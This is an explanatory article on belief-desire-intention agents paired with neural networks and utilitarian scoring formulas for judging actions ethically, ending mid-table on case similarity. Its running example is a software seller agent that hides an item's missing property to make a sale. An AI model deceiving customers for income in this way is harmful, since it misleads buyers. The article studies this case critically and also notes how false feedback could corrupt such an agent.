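# Belief-Desire-Intention Agents with Neural Networks for the Ethical Assessment of Actions

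## What BDI agents and neural networks are, and why they were combined

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over explicit records of information about its surroundings (beliefs), outcomes it should bring about (desires), and courses of action it has committed to (intentions). Programmers have built such agents since the 1980s for jobs that include sequencing aircraft and diagnosing faults on the space shuttle. A neural network is a numerical formula with many adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets from examples. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards people, have combined the two. The BDI agent deliberates, and the neural network assesses whether an available action is ethically permissible.

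### Intention as commitment

The BDI model began as a philosophical account of how people plan. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, argued that intention is a state of mind in its own right, which involves a commitment that desire lacks. On this view, the intention to stop a cab by raising an arm is more than a desire for a cab and a belief that raising the arm will stop one. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of someone who wishes to give a lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow. That person may do nothing about it until the wish becomes an intention, which leads them to cancel other plans and pack the laptop.

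In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that people settle some things in advance because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities. His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has decided to take the flight, he needs a way to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before weighing his options. He then compares a cab and a bus on speed, convenience and cost. His prior intentions create the problem of getting to the airport and also limit the solutions he considers. Bratman calls this limit a "filter of admissibility".

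Agents also tend not to reconsider their intentions. Bratman accepts that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped on reflection, because finding the better alternative would have taken more effort than it was worth. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary of his theory, an agent gives up an intention only when the agent has achieved it, believes it impossible, or abandons some larger intention that it served.

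Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into a design for a program. A compatibility filter discards options that clash with the agent's existing plans. A "filter override mechanism" lists the conditions under which the agent deliberates about a clashing option anyway. These conditions must be broad enough that the agent doesn't miss things that matter, but not so broad that it reconsiders at every surprise, because then planning saves it no effort.

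### From a logic to a working program

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, expressed the theory in a formal logic. They represent a possible world as a time tree, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. At each moment the agent has a set of belief-accessible worlds (the trees it believes possible), a set of goal-accessible worlds and a set of intention-accessible worlds. The formula BEL(φ) is true when φ holds in all the belief-accessible worlds, and GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) are defined the same way for the other two sets. Every belief-accessible tree must contain a goal-accessible tree, and every goal-accessible tree must contain an intention-accessible one.

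Because the links run in only one direction, an agent can believe that having a tooth filled always causes pain, and intend the filling, without intending the pain. An action's harmful side effects may therefore appear only among the agent's beliefs, and an ethical assessment based on intentions alone would miss them.

Theorem proving in such a logic can take unboundedly long, so it is impractical for a program that has to act. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) therefore simplified the theory. They restricted beliefs to simple facts about the present, without "or" and "if". They represented ways of achieving things as ready-made plans in a library, and intentions as stacks of plans in progress. The mental terms now refer to data structures, and Rao and Georgeff note that the belief component may be a variable or a database.

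Rao and Georgeff use air traffic management to argue that an agent needs all three components. A controller program needs beliefs because no single sensor reading gives it the whole wind field. It needs desires because it has several objectives (land this flight at 19:00, land that one at 19:01, keep the runway busy) and may be unable to meet them all. It needs intentions because recomputing the whole landing sequence at every change of wind would waste time it could use to act. But a program that never reconsidered its sequence would sooner or later follow an impossible one. In OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport, the sequencing agent kept to its schedule until all aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next aircraft could arrive on time. Rao and Georgeff call this single-minded commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts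 with its commitments, while an open-minded one lets changes in either overturn them. They leave the choice among these strategies to the designer.

### The reasoning cycle, step by step

A BDI agent repeats the same few steps. The steps below follow *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of BDI agents with learned parts. The example is a household robot whose two intentions are to collect a parcel from a shop and to be home at five o'clock to let in a plumber.

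1. Sensing. At a quarter past four the robot's camera registers a barrier across the main road. The program turns the image into a percept, "main road closed".
2. Belief revision. A function compares the percept with the stored beliefs, finds "main road open" among them, and replaces it, since the two cannot both be true.
3. Option generation. The parcel is still in the shop, so the program searches for plans that would get the robot there under its present beliefs. The main-road plan no longer qualifies. Two others do: a bus that goes the long way round, and a short cut through the neighbour's garden.
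4. Filtering. The bus would bring the robot home at ten past five, too late for the plumber, and the filter removes it. The garden survives and becomes an intention.
5. Plan execution. The robot carries out the first step of the plan, which takes it to the garden gate. Then the cycle begins again with new percepts.

Implementations divide the work differently. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) describes a generic interpreter whose loop has four lines: update the events, update the beliefs, select plans, execute one step. Plan selection covers both option generation and filtering. Each stored plan has a trigger (the goal or event it responds to) and a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply). When a step in a plan calls for a subgoal, the interpreter puts a plan for that subgoal on top of the stack.

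The stack lets a person see why the robot is at the gate. It lists, from the top down: cross the garden, reach the shop, collect the parcel. Rao and Georgeff's reasons for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions as identifiable structures included communication with humans and easier verification and maintenance. They report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans to model pilots in an air-combat simulation cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

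But the cycle doesn't test whether the robot may cross the garden. The filter compares options with the robot's other intentions and its beliefs about what is feasible, and neither covers the neighbour's flower beds. A programmer could add the context condition "the neighbour has given permission", but it would need exceptions for cases such as an emergency, a gate left open for visitors, or a neighbour who agreed in winter when nothing was growing. It is hard to list all these cases beforehand, even though each is easy to judge when it arises.

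### A small neural network

With a neural network, a program can make such judgements without anyone writing the list. The simplest kind, a feed-forward network, computes numbers in layers from the inputs to the output, with no loops. Suppose the network for the garden has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the neighbour has agreed and 0 if she has not. The second, x₂, is the expected damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The output y also lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means "acceptable".

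Between inputs and output sit the hidden units, here two of them, so named because their values are neither given as data nor reported as a result. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output unit does the same with the values of the hidden units.

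As an example with invented numbers, suppose one hidden unit has the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0, and the other has the weights −1 and 3 and the constant −1. The output unit weights their values by 2 and −3, with the constant 0. If the neighbour has agreed (x₁ = 1) but the damage will be considerable (x₂ = 0.8), the hidden units take the values σ(1.2) = 0.77 and σ(0.4) = 0.60. The output is then σ(2 × 0.77 − 3 × 0.60) = σ(−0.26) = 0.44, slightly on the side of "unacceptable".

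Suppose that a person has looked at this case and labelled it acceptable, t = 1. Training compares output and label by means of a cost function, for instance

E = ½(y − t)²

which here is about 0.16. For each weight the training procedure works out how E would change if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers E:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

The constant η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the two output weights move from 2 and −3 to 2.11 and −2.92, and these changes alone raise the output for the same case from 0.44 to 0.47. The method is called backpropagation because it uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the error back to the weights of the hidden units as well. One example shifts the weights only a little, so training goes through the whole set of labelled examples many times, until the error stops falling.

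With hidden units, the network can learn to count damage heavily or lightly depending on whether the neighbour had agreed. If the inputs fed straight into the output unit, damage would carry the same weight in both cases.

After training, the network returns an output even for combinations of inputs that were not among the examples. Nobody wrote the rule it applies, and the rule is hard to read afterwards because it is stored as numerical weights, such as −2.92, rather than as reasons. Agiollo and Omicini call such models subsymbolic, in contrast with symbolic programs, which manipulate expressions a human can interpret. What the network learns also depends on who labeled the examples, so it will not protect flower beds if those people did not care about them.

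### Machines that make moral decisions

BDI agents are one of many approaches researchers have tried for giving machines some ethical competence. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers that describe 48 machine ethics systems in enough detail to count as implementations. The survey builds on a classification that Allen and colleagues proposed in 2005. In a top-down design, programmers start from an ethical theory and have the machine apply it. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from data, as the garden network does. Hybrid designs combine the two.

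The word "hybrid" can describe a machine's ethics or its construction. Allen and colleagues use it for ethics that combine theory and learning. A BDI agent with a neural network attached is a hybrid in construction, because it combines symbolic reasoning and learning. Beliefs, desires and intentions carry no moral theory, so the ethics of such an agent may be entirely bottom-up. The agent is also a hybrid in Allen's sense if an ethical theory helps determine its assessments, for example by fixing which factors the network receives (a factor is a feature of an action that bears on whether it is right).

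The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four levels by how far ethics enters into them, as Tolmeijer and colleagues describe. An ethical-impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, like an assembly robot that takes over someone's job. An implicit ethical agent has no ethics in its software, but its designers have built it to be safe. The standard example is an aircraft autopilot. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to make decisions, and its normative premises can be found in its program or its reasoning. A full ethical agent makes explicit judgements and can justify them. Only humans are currently thought to qualify, partly because they have consciousness, free will and intentionality. Tolmeijer and colleagues criticise Moor for never defining "moral agent" and consider it debatable whether an autopilot is an agent.

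A BDI agent with a learned evaluator (the component that takes factors and returns a score or a verdict) is hard to place on this scale. If the errand robot stores the verdict "impermissible" as a belief and its filter acts on that belief, then its reasoning contains a normative premise, but the grounds for that premise are hidden in the network's weights. On a generous reading of Moor, the robot is an explicit ethical agent, but it doesn't qualify if the principles behind the verdict must also appear in its reasoning.

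### The case for joining them

The argument for combining the two is that each supplies something the other lacks. The BDI part provides explicit goals, stable commitments and a trace that people can read, but it can judge an option morally only if a programmer writes the judgement in. The neural network can learn judgements that nobody has managed to write as rules. On its own, though, the garden network has no goals, such as collecting a parcel or letting in a plumber, and it gives an answer only when another program hands it a case.

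Agiollo and Omicini argue more generally that machine learning could help BDI agents make better decisions, adapt to uncertain surroundings, and act more autonomously. These are expected benefits, and they would have to be shown separately for moral decisions. Their objection to "eliminativism" seems stronger. Eliminativism means building agents around learned models and dropping notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary, which they believe undermines sound engineering. People also need those notions to hold anyone to account for a moral decision. After a complaint from the neighbour, an engineer could use a hybrid robot's log to find out which goal the robot was pursuing, which routes it considered, which commitment ruled out the bus, and what verdict the evaluator gave on the garden, but not why the evaluator gave that verdict.

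The combination has limits that better training would not remove. An evaluator can use only the factors its designers chose as inputs, and the garden network has no input for an emergency. It also assesses only the options that the BDI part generates. If the plan library has no plan for ringing the neighbour's bell and asking, even a perfect evaluator could only reject the garden, and the parcel would stay in the shop. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) proposed an early hybrid of a BDI agent and a neural network in *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent*.

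## Turning ethically relevant factors into a score

The network in the neighbour's garden example took two factors, her consent and the expected damage, and returned a number. A programmer can also compute such a number with a formula, which needs no training and makes explicit how much each factor counts. Such formulas came before the learned evaluators, which are largely based on them. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the BDI agent with a neural network that appeared in 2009 bases its decisions on weighted features from hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the most pleasure, minus displeasure, summed over everyone affected.

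### Gips's weighted sum

Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper he first presented at a workshop in 1991, asked what a robot would need in order to judge actions by their consequences. It would need a description of the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to evaluate the result. A BDI agent already has beliefs for the description and a plan library for the actions. Its predictions are thin (the errand robot works out when the bus arrives, but not what happens to the flower beds). Gips locates the ethics in the evaluation, however, and for that he gives a general form:

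Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or goodness that person i would get, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the garden gives the robot's owner 3 units of pleasure and takes 2 away from the neighbour, while staying at home affects no one and scores 0. The weights then determine which action scores higher.

| Weighting scheme | Owner's weight | Neighbour's weight | Score for crossing |
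|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist: only the owner counts | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Altruist: everyone except the owner counts | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Universalist: all count equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra weight for the worse off, here the neighbour | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Given the same facts, the robot goes through the garden under two of these schemes and stays at home under two. Gips's egoist considers only himself. A robot presumably has no pleasure of its own to consider, so the nearest equivalent is a robot that serves only its owner. Gips also suspects that most people give extra weight to those they know well. Classic utilitarianism is the universalist scheme.

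Strictly maximising the sum is very demanding. Gips remarks that a utilitarian on the way into a restaurant ought to ask whether the money would do more good feeding starving children. Similarly, a robot that considered everything it could physically do might never fetch another parcel, because some other action would always produce a higher sum. A BDI agent's plan library prevents this by limiting the options, but that limit is an engineering restriction with no basis in utilitarian theory.

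### Jeremy

In 2004, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described a program that computes the sum, which they named Jeremy after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) called hedonistic act utilitarianism ideally suited to the task. Bentham had thought of moral decisions as a kind of arithmetic, so the theory was already partly formalised.

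For each available action, Jeremy needs a list of the people affected. For each person it needs the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (say, from −2 to 2), its duration (say, in days) and the probability that it will occur. It then computes

total net pleasure = Σ (intensityᵢ × durationᵢ × probabilityᵢ)

This is Gips's formula with every weight set to 1 and each pᵢ broken into three parts. The owner's 3 units might be a mild pleasure (1) that lasts three days and is certain to occur. The neighbour's −2 might be a strong displeasure (−2) that lasts two days, with an even chance that she notices the damage (−2 × 2 × 0.5).

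Jeremy recommends the action with the highest total, even if that total is negative. If the neighbour is sure to notice, her share doubles to −4 and crossing the garden totals −1, so the robot should stay at home. But if going without the parcel itself counts as −3 for the owner, staying at home scores −3 and crossing, at −1, becomes the right action. Measuring the durations in hours instead of days multiplies every total by 24, so the ranking stays the same.

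A program might well follow this theory more faithfully than people do, since people tend to estimate where the theory requires calculation, and to favour their friends. The objections are to the theory itself. Because it adds up future pleasures, it can justify sacrificing one person for a larger gain to others. It also ignores what people deserve, because that depends on what they did in the past. Promises are made in the past too, so if the owner promised last spring to keep off the flower beds, Jeremy can count the promise only through the displeasure that somebody will feel when the robot breaks it.

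### W.D.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that Jeremy's developers created a second program, W.D., in response to criticism that act utilitarianism does not always agree with intuition. W.D. follows several duties instead of one. It is named after W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have a number of prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. He listed seven: keeping promises (fidelity), making good one's past wrongs (reparation), gratitude, justice, doing good to others (beneficence), improving oneself, and not harming others.

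W.D. scores an action on as many of the seven as the case involves. As Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, the user enters a value for how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and the program selects the action with the highest weighted sum:

score of action a = Σ w_d × v_d(a)

where v_d(a) is the value for duty d and w_d is the weight of that duty. Suppose that crossing the garden gets −2 for fidelity because of the promise, −1 for harm to the neighbour, and +2 for beneficence towards the owner. With equal weights the sum is −1, and staying at home, at 0, wins. Doubling the weight of beneficence raises the sum to +1 and sends the robot through the flower beds.

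Ross gave no formula for such conflicts and left them to judgement, so the weights, which decide the hard cases, are an addition to his theory. Fixed weights are also poorly suited to factors whose importance changes with the context. However, W.D. can count a wrong that nobody feels. If there is no chance that the neighbour finds out about the broken promise, Jeremy multiplies by a probability of 0, which removes her from the total, while W.D. still scores the broken promise at −2.

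Much of the moral judgement happens before W.D. starts to add, because a person has to notice that the promise covers this case and decide that crossing the beds violates it strongly rather than slightly. Tolmeijer and colleagues call more generally for machines that process input cases automatically, so that nobody has to encode every variable by hand. For W.D., that would mean automating the judgements that Ross thought difficult.

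### Humans, organizations and artificial agents

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee went back to pleasure for their Casuist BDI-agent of 2009, whose name comes from casuistry, moral reasoning that starts from settled cases. Their change to the utilitarian sum was to distinguish the kinds of entity that an action affects. The evaluator keeps one total for humans, one for organizations and one for artificial agents, and each total has the form

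T = Σ (weightᵢ × intensityᵢ × probabilityᵢ × durationᵢ)

The sum should include intensity, although at least one later survey prints it without, as weight × probability × duration. That version can't measure pleasure, because probabilities, durations and weights for how much somebody matters are never negative, so a day of grief would raise the total as much as an equally likely day of delight. It also conflicts with Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's companion paper of the same year, *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain*, which describes the amount of pleasure or displeasure, together with its duration, as the basic core of the Casuist agent's evaluator.

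The three totals are one answer to the question Gips left open of who or what counts as a person. He lists strangers, foreigners, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. Giving organizations a separate total avoids treating a company as just another person, but it is unclear what an organization's pleasure would be. If it means staff satisfaction, the staff may already be included in the total for humans, so the evaluator would count them twice. If it means profit, the formula adds money to feelings, and someone has to decide how to convert one into the other.

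### Four factors for judging a seller

The companion paper (CBR stands for case-based reasoning, the method of solving a new problem by adapting the solution of a similar old one) sets the evaluator to work in a shop. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee propose four factors for judging an action:

- the amount of pleasure or displeasure of each person affected
- the duration of that pleasure or displeasure
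- the responsibility of whoever acts
- the voluntariness of the action

The amount and duration of pleasure come from hedonistic act utilitarianism. Responsibility and voluntariness come from Catholic moral theory, through an article in which Wilhelmiina Hämäläinen proposed formulas for the degree of voluntariness. In her account, voluntariness depends on ignorance, passion, fear, violence and habit. Unavoidable ignorance destroys it, as does external violence, provided the person withholds consent. Ignorance that the person could have overcome only lessens it.

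Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee also draw on the philosopher Diane Jeske's partly Kantian view of duties to oneself and others. Jeske defends a duty to promote the happiness of one's own friends and family, but not of everyone. Her view would fit poorly with a sum in which all persons count equally. They give no formula for it and leave it to future work.

The calculation uses only the amount and duration of pleasure. If a seller who deceives customers by hiding a defect causes the same disappointment as a seller whose catalogue contains an error nobody could have detected, both get the same score. Voluntariness would distinguish the two cases, but the calculation does not include it.

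### The seller who hides the details

The seller in the example is a program, either a robot in a shop or a software agent in an online store, and its goal is to increase the shop's income. A human buyer asks for an item with properties a, b and c, but the seller has only an item with a, b and d. The seller finds no similar case in its memory, so it chooses an action based on its goal. It hides the item's details because that makes a sale more likely, and the buyer takes the item home.

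Afterwards the buyer reports how the purchase turned out, in words that the evaluator converts into numbers: none is 0, very low 0.2, low 0.4, average 0.6, high 0.8 and very high 1. The buyer's pleasure was average and lasted for an average time. The displeasure was high, but its duration was low. The evaluator multiplies each amount by its duration and subtracts displeasure from pleasure:

score = (0.6 × 0.6) − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04

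A table of cut-offs then turns the score into a verdict.

| Score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to below 0.2 | full unethical |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | unethical |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | so so |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | ethical |
| 0.8 to 1 | full ethical |

At 0.04 the sale counts as "full unethical", and the seller stores the case with that evaluation for later use.

The score gives little support to so harsh a verdict, even though most people would agree that the seller behaved badly. It is positive, so by the buyer's own report the purchase brought slightly more pleasure than displeasure. For a utilitarian, hiding property d was wrong if telling the buyer about it would have led to a better result, and right if every alternative would have been worse. The evaluator grades the sale without comparing it to the alternatives, so its verdict on this score depends entirely on the cut-offs.

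### Testing the scale

The score for a single buyer can range from −1 to 1, not from 0 to 1 as the paper states. A buyer with very high displeasure of very long duration and no pleasure produces a score of 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. The table has no verdict for negative scores. A sale that brings low pleasure for a low duration and high displeasure for a high duration scores 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48, so the evaluator has no label for it, even though it is plainly worse than the action in the example.

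The upper half is also faulty, because it rates many harmless actions as unethical. One that gives someone average pleasure for an average time scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is "unethical" in the table. An action that affects nobody scores 0 and is "full unethical". The scale has five amounts of pleasure above zero and five durations, which make 25 combinations without any displeasure. Only six of them are rated "ethical" or better, four are "so so", and the other fifteen are "unethical" or "full unethical". This happens because the product of two fractions is smaller than either of them. The cut-offs divide the range from 0 to 1 evenly, as if 0.6 were still the middling value, but after multiplication the middling value is 0.36.

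One repair would be to stretch the table over the true range by adding 1 to each score and halving the result. The harmless action then scores 0.68 ("ethical") and the action without effect scores 0.5 ("so so"), but the deceptive sale scores 0.52, which is also "so so". The same buyer's report can therefore receive "full unethical" or "so so", depending on where the designer sets the boundaries between labels. The original verdict matched common opinion about hiding a product's details only because the original table rates nearly everything as unethical.

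The problem gets worse when more people are counted. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee count only the buyer for simplicity and say that a more precise calculation should include everyone affected. With the same cut-offs, though, a trick played on fifteen buyers with identical results would score 15 × 0.04 = 0.6, which is "ethical", and one played on twenty would be "full ethical". Averaging over the buyers would avoid this, but it would treat a fraud on twenty people as no worse than a fraud on one.

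Testing the table on a few simple cases, such as the harmless action and the action without effect, would have exposed these faults. Designers of other machines have had similar trouble with hand-set numbers. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot Asimov's three laws of robotics, rules from science fiction that rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. Each violation had a negative utility, with the largest penalty for harm to a human. Every few seconds the robot predicted the results of its plan and changed course if they violated a law. Nallur calls the robot's ethics "extremely fragile" because a typo that left the code valid could completely reverse its priorities.

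Designers can also fit the numbers to human judgements. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a military system by Reed and colleagues that balances principles such as military necessity and the protection of civilians. Its designers calibrated the weight of each principle on a scenario, then surveyed experts and laypeople for their own assessments. Somebody still has to choose the scenario and the people to ask, but at least the weights depend on more than the programmer's sense of what looks right. The seller's cut-offs could have been calibrated in the same way.

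### Whose pleasure, and how to add it

The choice of factors is a separate problem that better cut-offs would not fix. In the seller example, the designers chose pleasure and its duration, and they let one person report on both. The inputs do not include whether the seller deceived anyone. If the buyer never discovers the missing property and enjoys the item enormously for years, the score is 1 × 1 − 0 = 1, and hiding the details counts as "full ethical". This score measures the buyer's satisfaction, but people object to deceit even when it succeeds.

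Tolmeijer and colleagues list three difficulties for machines that take their values from ordinary people: who belongs to the group (standing), how to obtain their values (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The seller has all three even with a single customer. For example, the calculation gives no standing to the owner of a rival shop that had the right item in stock and lost the sale, or to the friend who receives the item as a birthday gift.

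The score depends on converting words such as "low" and "high" into numbers. The table spaces "low", "average" and "high" evenly, and the result is sensitive to this spacing. If "low" were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the same report from the buyer would give 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04, which is outside the scale. Two buyers may also mean different things by "high". Gips saw this as a tremendous problem for consequentialist robots, since they would need to predict pleasure or well-being in a form that can be added up, or at least compared, between individuals. His robot and Jeremy have to do this in advance. The seller's task is easier because it waits for the buyer's report, but by then the buyer has already paid for the wrong item.

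Adding up the scores would be a problem even if the measurements were perfect. A shop that causes one customer the worst possible experience (−1) and gives nine others a small pleasure of 0.12 each has a total of 0.08, slightly better than the seller in the example. One scheme that Gips considers gives extra weight to the less fortunate, but this helps the unlucky customer only if he was already badly off. The total is also the same whether he agreed to the risk or knew nothing about it.

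Even for one person, adding the factors together also loses information about how the total came about. A seller who wishes a departing customer a good day might cause very low pleasure for a very short time, and no displeasure. The score is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the same as for the seller who hid the details, and both actions are rated "full unethical". An evaluator that received the amounts and durations separately, instead of their sum, could at least tell the two actions apart.

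## An agent that learns from its own judged cases

The evaluator scored the deceptive sale at 0.04 only after the buyer had taken the wrong item home. The seller can still use that score to treat later buyers better if it remembers what it did and how it turned out. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee designed the Casuist BDI-agent to learn in this way. It stores its past actions with an ethical evaluation of each, and consults them before it acts.

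### Cases in place of rules

The memory works by case-based reasoning. The program retrieves a stored problem that resembles the new one, reuses the old solution, revises it where it doesn't fit, and retains the result as a new case. The technique suits problems for which people find it easier to give examples than to state rules, such as whether a robot may cross a garden. If the errand robot had a record of earlier crossings and how the neighbours reacted, it could look for one that resembled today's.

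Casuists reason about morality in a similar way. They begin with cases on which people agree, and judge doubtful cases by their likeness to these. General principles may emerge from the cases, as legal doctrines emerge from precedents. McLaren's program SIROCCO, as Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, stays close to this tradition. It draws on cases that the National Society of Professional Engineers had already decided. Given a new case, it looks up the relevant past cases and provisions of the society's code.

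The Casuist BDI-agent starts without a stock of settled cases. It adds cases to its memory only as it acts, each with a verdict that the evaluator computes from reported pleasure and displeasure. The agent therefore reasons from past cases, as a casuist does, but judges them on largely utilitarian grounds.

### How the agent chooses and stores

The agent describes each situation with the pair ⟨E, P⟩ for the state of the environment and the problem it faces there, and the triple ⟨B, D, I⟩ for its beliefs, desires and intentions at that moment. The retriever compares this description with the problems in the case memory. The evaluator runs only after the agent acts. It receives the situation, the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and feedback on the action, although the seller's score uses only the feedback.

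Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee give the procedure as a short algorithm. Together with the evaluation, which they describe in their text, it has eight steps:

1. The agent looks up its current beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. It senses the environment and the problem.
3. The retriever searches the case memory for a similar situation.
4. If there is no similar case, the agent selects an action that suits its goals and circumstances, as any BDI agent would.
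5. If there is one and its verdict was ethical, the agent repeats the stored action.
6. If there is one and its verdict was unethical, the agent goes back to its goals and selects an action from the alternatives.
7. The agent acts, and the evaluator assesses the result.
8. The agent stores the situation, the action and the evaluation as a new case.

In the text, the agent must choose among other actions at step 6, but the algorithm repeats the instruction from step 4 word for word and never excludes the action that failed. A seller that still wants more income, and still expects to sell more by hiding details, would hide them again.

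Excluding the failed action would only partly fix this, because the retriever returns a single case. Suppose that, instead of hiding property d, the seller lies to the second buyer by saying that d is better than c, and that sale also goes badly. For the third buyer, the retriever may return the case of the lie, and the seller, now barred only from lying, may hide d again. To learn from both sales, the seller would have to retrieve every similar case and exclude all the actions that failed.

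Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee equate the new choice in step 6 with the "revise" step of case-based reasoning. Revision normally keeps the sound parts of the old solution. For example, the seller could offer the same item again and this time mention that it has d instead of c. The seller instead discards the old solution and starts again from its goals, so it learns only one thing to avoid from the case.

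The agent also stops searching once it finds an action judged ethical. It repeats that action in every similar situation without checking whether another would be better, whereas a strict utilitarian would keep looking for the best one.

### What the seller remembers

After the sale, the case memory contains one entry with three parts.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | A buyer wants an item with a, b and c; the shop has one with a, b and d; the seller wants to increase its income |
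| Solution | Hide the details and sell the item |
| Outcome | 0.04, "full unethical" |

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee read this entry as a rule of selling ethics that, for a seller who wants to increase income, "it is full unethical to conceal the concrete information about attributes of an item". The rule is sensible, but it covers any item, attribute and buyer, while the entry records one sale. The entry equally supports the rule that a seller should never sell an item without c to someone who asked for c, even with full disclosure. A single case can't show which of its features made the action wrong. The researchers supplied the generalisation themselves, since the algorithm has no step that forms rules.

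The next entry in memory could undo what the agent learned. Suppose the seller tells another buyer about property d, and she thanks it and leaves. She feels neither pleasure nor displeasure, so the score is 0, and honesty now has a lower score in memory than deceit. The agent would give up many other harmless actions after one try, because the scale rates most of them as unethical.

### The ethics producer system

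Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee want to collect such rules for whole fields of work. They consider philosophers' applied ethics too abstract to compare with what a program does, and they expect stored cases to be concrete enough. They propose an "ethics producer system", which simulates a field such as selling. In its environment, "normal agents" with their own beliefs, desires and intentions represent the people or programs that work in the field. An ethics producer agent acts among them, runs the eight steps and fills the case memory.

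Engineers could then compare the behaviour of other artificial agents in that field with the stored cases. They could also use the cases to design implicit ethical agents, Moor's term for machines that are safe by design. The method applies to any field that a multi-agent simulation can reproduce.

The rules can only be as good as the reactions of the simulated agents, and those reactions depend on the designer's moral assumptions. In the selling example the buyer is a human, who can be disappointed in ways that no designer foresaw. If the buyer is a program, the designer has to specify how much displeasure it reports when property c is missing. A designer who forgets that buyers resent being deceived will get rules that treat deceit in selling as harmless.

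### The first buyer

In a new situation the Casuist BDI-agent has no ethical guidance, because step 4 considers only its goals and circumstances. The seller learns that deceiving buyers is wrong only after deceiving its first one. People also learn from their mistakes, and in a shop a refund may be enough to repair the damage. The same procedure would be unacceptable for a robot that hands out medicine, because its first mistake could kill a patient.

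A simulation with programs as buyers avoids this drawback, but the buyers' reactions are invented. Human volunteers shopping with play money might be a better compromise, although they would lose nothing by a bad purchase and might report less displeasure than real customers.

Another remedy would be to fill the agent's memory with cases that people have judged before it starts work. The agent would then have precedents from the start, as SIROCCO does, but somebody would have to choose the judges. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose case-based reasoning for aligning AI systems in general, to complement methods that give a system a written list of principles. They also ask whose values a system should follow when individuals and communities disagree. In the seller's shop, a merchants' association and a consumers' association might judge the same sale differently.

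### Feedback from the people affected

After the first sale, what the seller agent learns depends on what buyers report. A deceit that the buyer never discovers gets a high score. Because step 5 makes the agent repeat any action with an ethical verdict, this single error of assessment becomes a policy. Hiding the details more effectively therefore makes the agent more likely to keep hiding them.

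Honest buyers can also mislead it. The evaluator requires the duration of the displeasure, which nobody can report until it is over. If the seller asks the day after the sale, the buyer has to guess. If the seller waits a year, it may deceive many more buyers because the verdict on the first sale is not yet in its memory. Some of the buyers with the worst experiences may never reply because they have given up on the shop.

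Outsiders can also influence the agent through feedback. A rival shop could buy a few items and report very high displeasure after each honest sale. The seller would store these sales as unethical and try something else. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee include no check on whether a report is true.

### What counts as similar

The retriever needs a measure of similarity, and Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee leave its details out of their account. A common choice is to compare two cases feature by feature and take a weighted average:

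similarity = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the two cases agree on feature i and 0 if they don't, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature.

Suppose a buyer asks for a kettle that switches itself off, and the shop has only one that doesn't. The memory holds two cases. In one, the seller hid the colour of a kettle, and the buyer came to love it, so the verdict was "ethical". In the other, the seller hid that a heater had no automatic switch-off, the heater scorched the buyer's carpet, and the verdict was "full unethical". The retriever compares the product, the price range, and whether the missing property concerns safety. Both kettles cost about the same, and the heater cost much more.

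| Stored case | Same product | Same price range | Same answer on safety | Similarity, equal weights | Similarity, safety weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the kettle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Switch-off of the heater | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

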